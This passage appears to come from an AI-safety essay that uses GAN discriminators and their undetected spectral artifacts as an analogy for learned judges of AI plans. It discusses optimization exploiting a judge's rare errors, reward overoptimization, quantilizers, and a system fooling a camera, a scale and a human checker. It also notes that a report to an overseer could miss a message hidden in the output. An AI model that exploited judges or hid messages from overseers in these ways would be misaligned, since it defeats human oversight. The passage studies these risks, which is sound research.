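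However, an artifact that persists through training does not prove that the discriminator failed to detect it. Discriminators could usually still tell generated images from real ones at the end of training, and a low score does not stop a GAN from producing an image but only changes the generator's weights, sometimes in an unhelpful direction. A judge that could reject images might have rejected many of the same ones. The experiment with adjustable pixels is stronger evidence for the pessimistic interpretation, because the discriminator had largely stopped penalizing images that were still wrong, but it used only ten images of 64 pixels.

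### GAN faces as evidence that learned concepts come close

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) drew a much more hopeful conclusion from GANs. Grace was responding to Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one component could ruin the result. In his example, a system that lacks the value of boredom might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace objected that the argument is about removing a component completely, which is little evidence about small errors.

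By the same reasoning, she argued, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose does not look like a typical face. But trained networks hardly ever make such mistakes. She showed eight unselected faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, and all of them had noses. She recalled one exception, a face made of neon green goo, and guessed that developers could make such failures rare. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network learns from many examples instead of a list. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might well act on them better than she did.

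Grace made an exception for a system that only pretends to have the right values until it can act freely, since its real values could be almost anything. She also pointed out that people's values differ, so a system does not need to copy any one person's values perfectly to be acceptable.

The website used a StyleGAN, a kind of network whose output simple classifiers can recognize. This does not refute her argument. The finest waves in a large photograph are extremely faint, and someone who wants a picture of a face has little reason to care about errors in them. Correcting the spectrum often left the FID almost unchanged or made it worse. On this interpretation, the GAN had learned nearly everything that mattered about faces, and its remaining errors were mostly harmless.

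Whether an error is harmless depends on the use of the image. A person looking at a generated map does not need its faint high frequencies, but CycleGAN's other generator uses them to reconstruct a photograph. Human viewers could also recognize some of the faces as generated and could see StyleGAN's droplets. Still, people can overlook a large statistical difference, as they did in these images, and this matters more when they are judging the safety of a plan than the appearance of a face.

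### Sampling a face and searching for the highest score

Critics of the analogy replied that generating a typical face is different from searching for the most face-like image. A GAN's generator draws samples that resemble its training images, while a system that pursues a goal may compare many options and choose the one with the highest score. The critics expected that if a program searched for the image that a discriminator or face classifier scored highest, the result would look strange and not like a human face.

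The defenders answered that nobody generates faces this way. Setting StyleGAN2's random input to zero, its most probable value, produces an ordinary face. In their view, the analogy compared faces with learned values and did not require a discriminator that could withstand unlimited search. The critics responded that sampling is not enough for a system meant to outperform people, because there are no examples of superhuman performance to sample from. Such a system would have to optimize a learned score, and that score would have to remain accurate for the unusual options the system found.

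Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a small error. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of an option $s$ and $\hat U(s)$ the learned estimate. Suppose that they differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ for every option. If $\hat s$ has the highest learned score and $s^*$ is truly the best, then

$$U(\hat s)\ge\hat U(\hat s)-\varepsilon\ge\hat U(s^*)-\varepsilon\ge U(s^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The chosen option is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, however thorough the search.

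Realistic samples show only that a learned judge's errors are rare or small on typical cases, so they don't rule out a large error on an unusual one. Suppose a learned score is correct for 999,999 options but 100 points too high for one terrible option. The average error is only 0.0001 points. Choosing at random picks the terrible option once in a million tries on average, but a search for the highest score picks it every time if the extra 100 points put it first.

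The critics were making a prediction about the most face-like image, and one of them admitted to not having tried the search. But the general problem is well established. Adversarial examples show that small changes to an image can mislead a classifier that works well on ordinary images. Developers of language models have also seen the problem when they train a model against a learned estimate of human ratings. The real ratings improve at first, but with too much training they fall while the estimated ratings keep rising.

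One option between sampling and a full search is the "quantilizer" described by Taylor and colleagues, which chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of possible actions. If one action in a million would fool the judge, such actions can make up at most one in 10,000 of the top 1%, even if all of them are in it. This limits the damage from errors nobody has discovered. The difficulty is defining a random action so that the top 1% usually contains something that solves the task.

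Critics also pointed out that people can judge faces almost perfectly but are much worse at judging plans. A picture of a face only has to look right, but a plan that looks good may still have bad consequences. Developers can also correct a face generator after it produces green goo, but they may not be able to correct a powerful system after it makes a catastrophic mistake. One defender replied that a system that failed once in a million times would still be far safer than the systems he had feared.

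Beyond GANs, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the concern that machine learning will produce strange, inhuman drives that work in training but become catastrophic in unfamiliar situations. It concludes that the concern has force but is less worrying than Yudkowsky believes. The essay is about a system's own motivations, whereas a judge of typicality is meant to restrict a system whose motivations may be wrong.

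### Judges that receive other representations

A more practical response is to add judges that receive the output in another form. This worked fairly well for the known spectral error. Jung and Keuper's very small spectral discriminator made generated faces harder to detect, although on larger images it was less effective and sometimes reduced image quality more. The benefit came from using the reduced spectrum as input rather than from adding computing power.

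This suggests checking plans with several narrow tests instead of one general judge of typicality. One test could examine a plan's use of money and another its physical side effects. Each would need to measure something the others miss, so training several copies of the same judge may not be enough. Pathak and Dufour trained generators against one frozen classifier, but the generators also evaded other classifiers of the same design, evidently because the classifiers had learned similar clues.

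Researchers knew to examine the spectrum because generated images had peaks and slopes there that photographs lacked. Once they had found the error, they could write a loss or build a discriminator for it, but they can't do this for a flaw that nobody has noticed. The generators that evaded Pathak and Dufour's old classifiers still had other flaws, which newly trained classifiers detected.

Taylor and colleagues raised a similar objection to adding more sensors. Suppose a system has to put a sandwich in a room, and a camera, a scale and a person check whether it has. It could show the camera a realistic picture, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person. Better sensors make this harder, but the researchers doubted that adding them would work for highly capable systems. They preferred a goal about the sandwich itself, so that fooling every sensor would not count as success,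 but they did not know how to specify one reliably.

Christiano proposed that a system should produce a report along with each action, to help an overseer evaluate it. A system that writes a story, for example, could list the works it had copied from. This would give the overseer evidence that the story alone does not provide. But someone still has to decide what the report should cover, and a report about plagiarism would not reveal a message hidden in the story.

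### How a discriminator differs from a judge of plans

A GAN's discriminator is designed to guide learning, not to certify finished images. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* discusses a test in which BigGAN's developers found that its discriminator correctly classified more than 98% of the real photographs in its training set but only 50% to 55% of other real photographs. They concluded that the discriminator had memorized its training images, which they considered compatible with its role of giving the generator a useful signal. A commenter added that ranking images by a discriminator's score did not match their realism well, even after a programming error was fixed.

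A judge of plans that performed like BigGAN's discriminator would reject about half of all ordinary plans, so it would be useless even if it had guided training well. Developers would presumably test a real judge on new examples and try to make it generalize. Such a judge might catch errors that a discriminator misses, which weakens the pessimistic argument. But Grace's faces are also limited evidence about judges, because the generator produced them, and their quality does not mean that the discriminator had learned a reliable concept of a face. Separate detectors are a better model for the practical approach, because researchers at least test them on images they were not trained on.

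The discriminator also keeps training as the generator changes, while a judge of plans might stay fixed after deployment. In an interview in The Batch's *GAN Special Issue!*, Ian Goodfellow said he had once thought of scoring a speech synthesis contest with something like a discriminator. He decided against it because contestants could too easily have cheated by overfitting to that particular network. A system has more opportunity to find and exploit errors in a fixed judge, so the pessimistic argument may apply more strongly to such a judge. The optimistic evidence is also weaker for a fixed judge, because GANs learned to generate faces from a discriminator that kept adapting.

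But the discriminator's task is harder because the generator keeps changing, and You and colleagues suggested this as a reason that detectable errors remain in the images. A judge that examined many outputs of one unchanging system might therefore detect flaws that a discriminator missed. It could lose this advantage if the system then trained against it, as Pathak and Dufour's generators did against their frozen classifiers.

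Most of the spectral artifacts had no known benefit for the generator. They were side effects of its architecture and training and were not selected for their effect on people, which helps explain why they were mostly harmless. A planning system, however, might gain from an unusual solution because it is cheaper or faster. Optimization would then favour errors in the judge that let such solutions through, whether or not those solutions harmed people. CycleGAN is a closer comparison to this case than an ordinary GAN, because its reconstruction loss rewards the generator for hiding information in its images. The success of added judges against unrewarded artifacts may therefore overstate how well they would work against rewarded ones.

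Detectors have another advantage because researchers train them on finished images with known labels. Dzanic and colleagues used 100 training images from each GAN, and images from the same generator tended to have the same kind of error. A judge of a novel plan may have no earlier examples of the plan's flaw, and waiting for 100 harmful plans would defeat the judge's purpose. Detectors also transfer unreliably to new kinds of generators. The GAN detectors that Ricker and colleagues tested missed most images from diffusion models.

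This makes the discriminator's failure somewhat less surprising, since it had to find the error without a fixed, labelled collection of images from the finished generator. It also makes the practical approach less promising for unfamiliar plans. The image detectors most like a judge of typicality learn only from real photographs, for example by modelling how predictable their pixels are. They depend on regularities that photographs share, such as the steady fall in power towards high frequencies. It is an open question whether ordinary plans have regularities that are as easy to measure and whose absence would reveal a dangerous plan.
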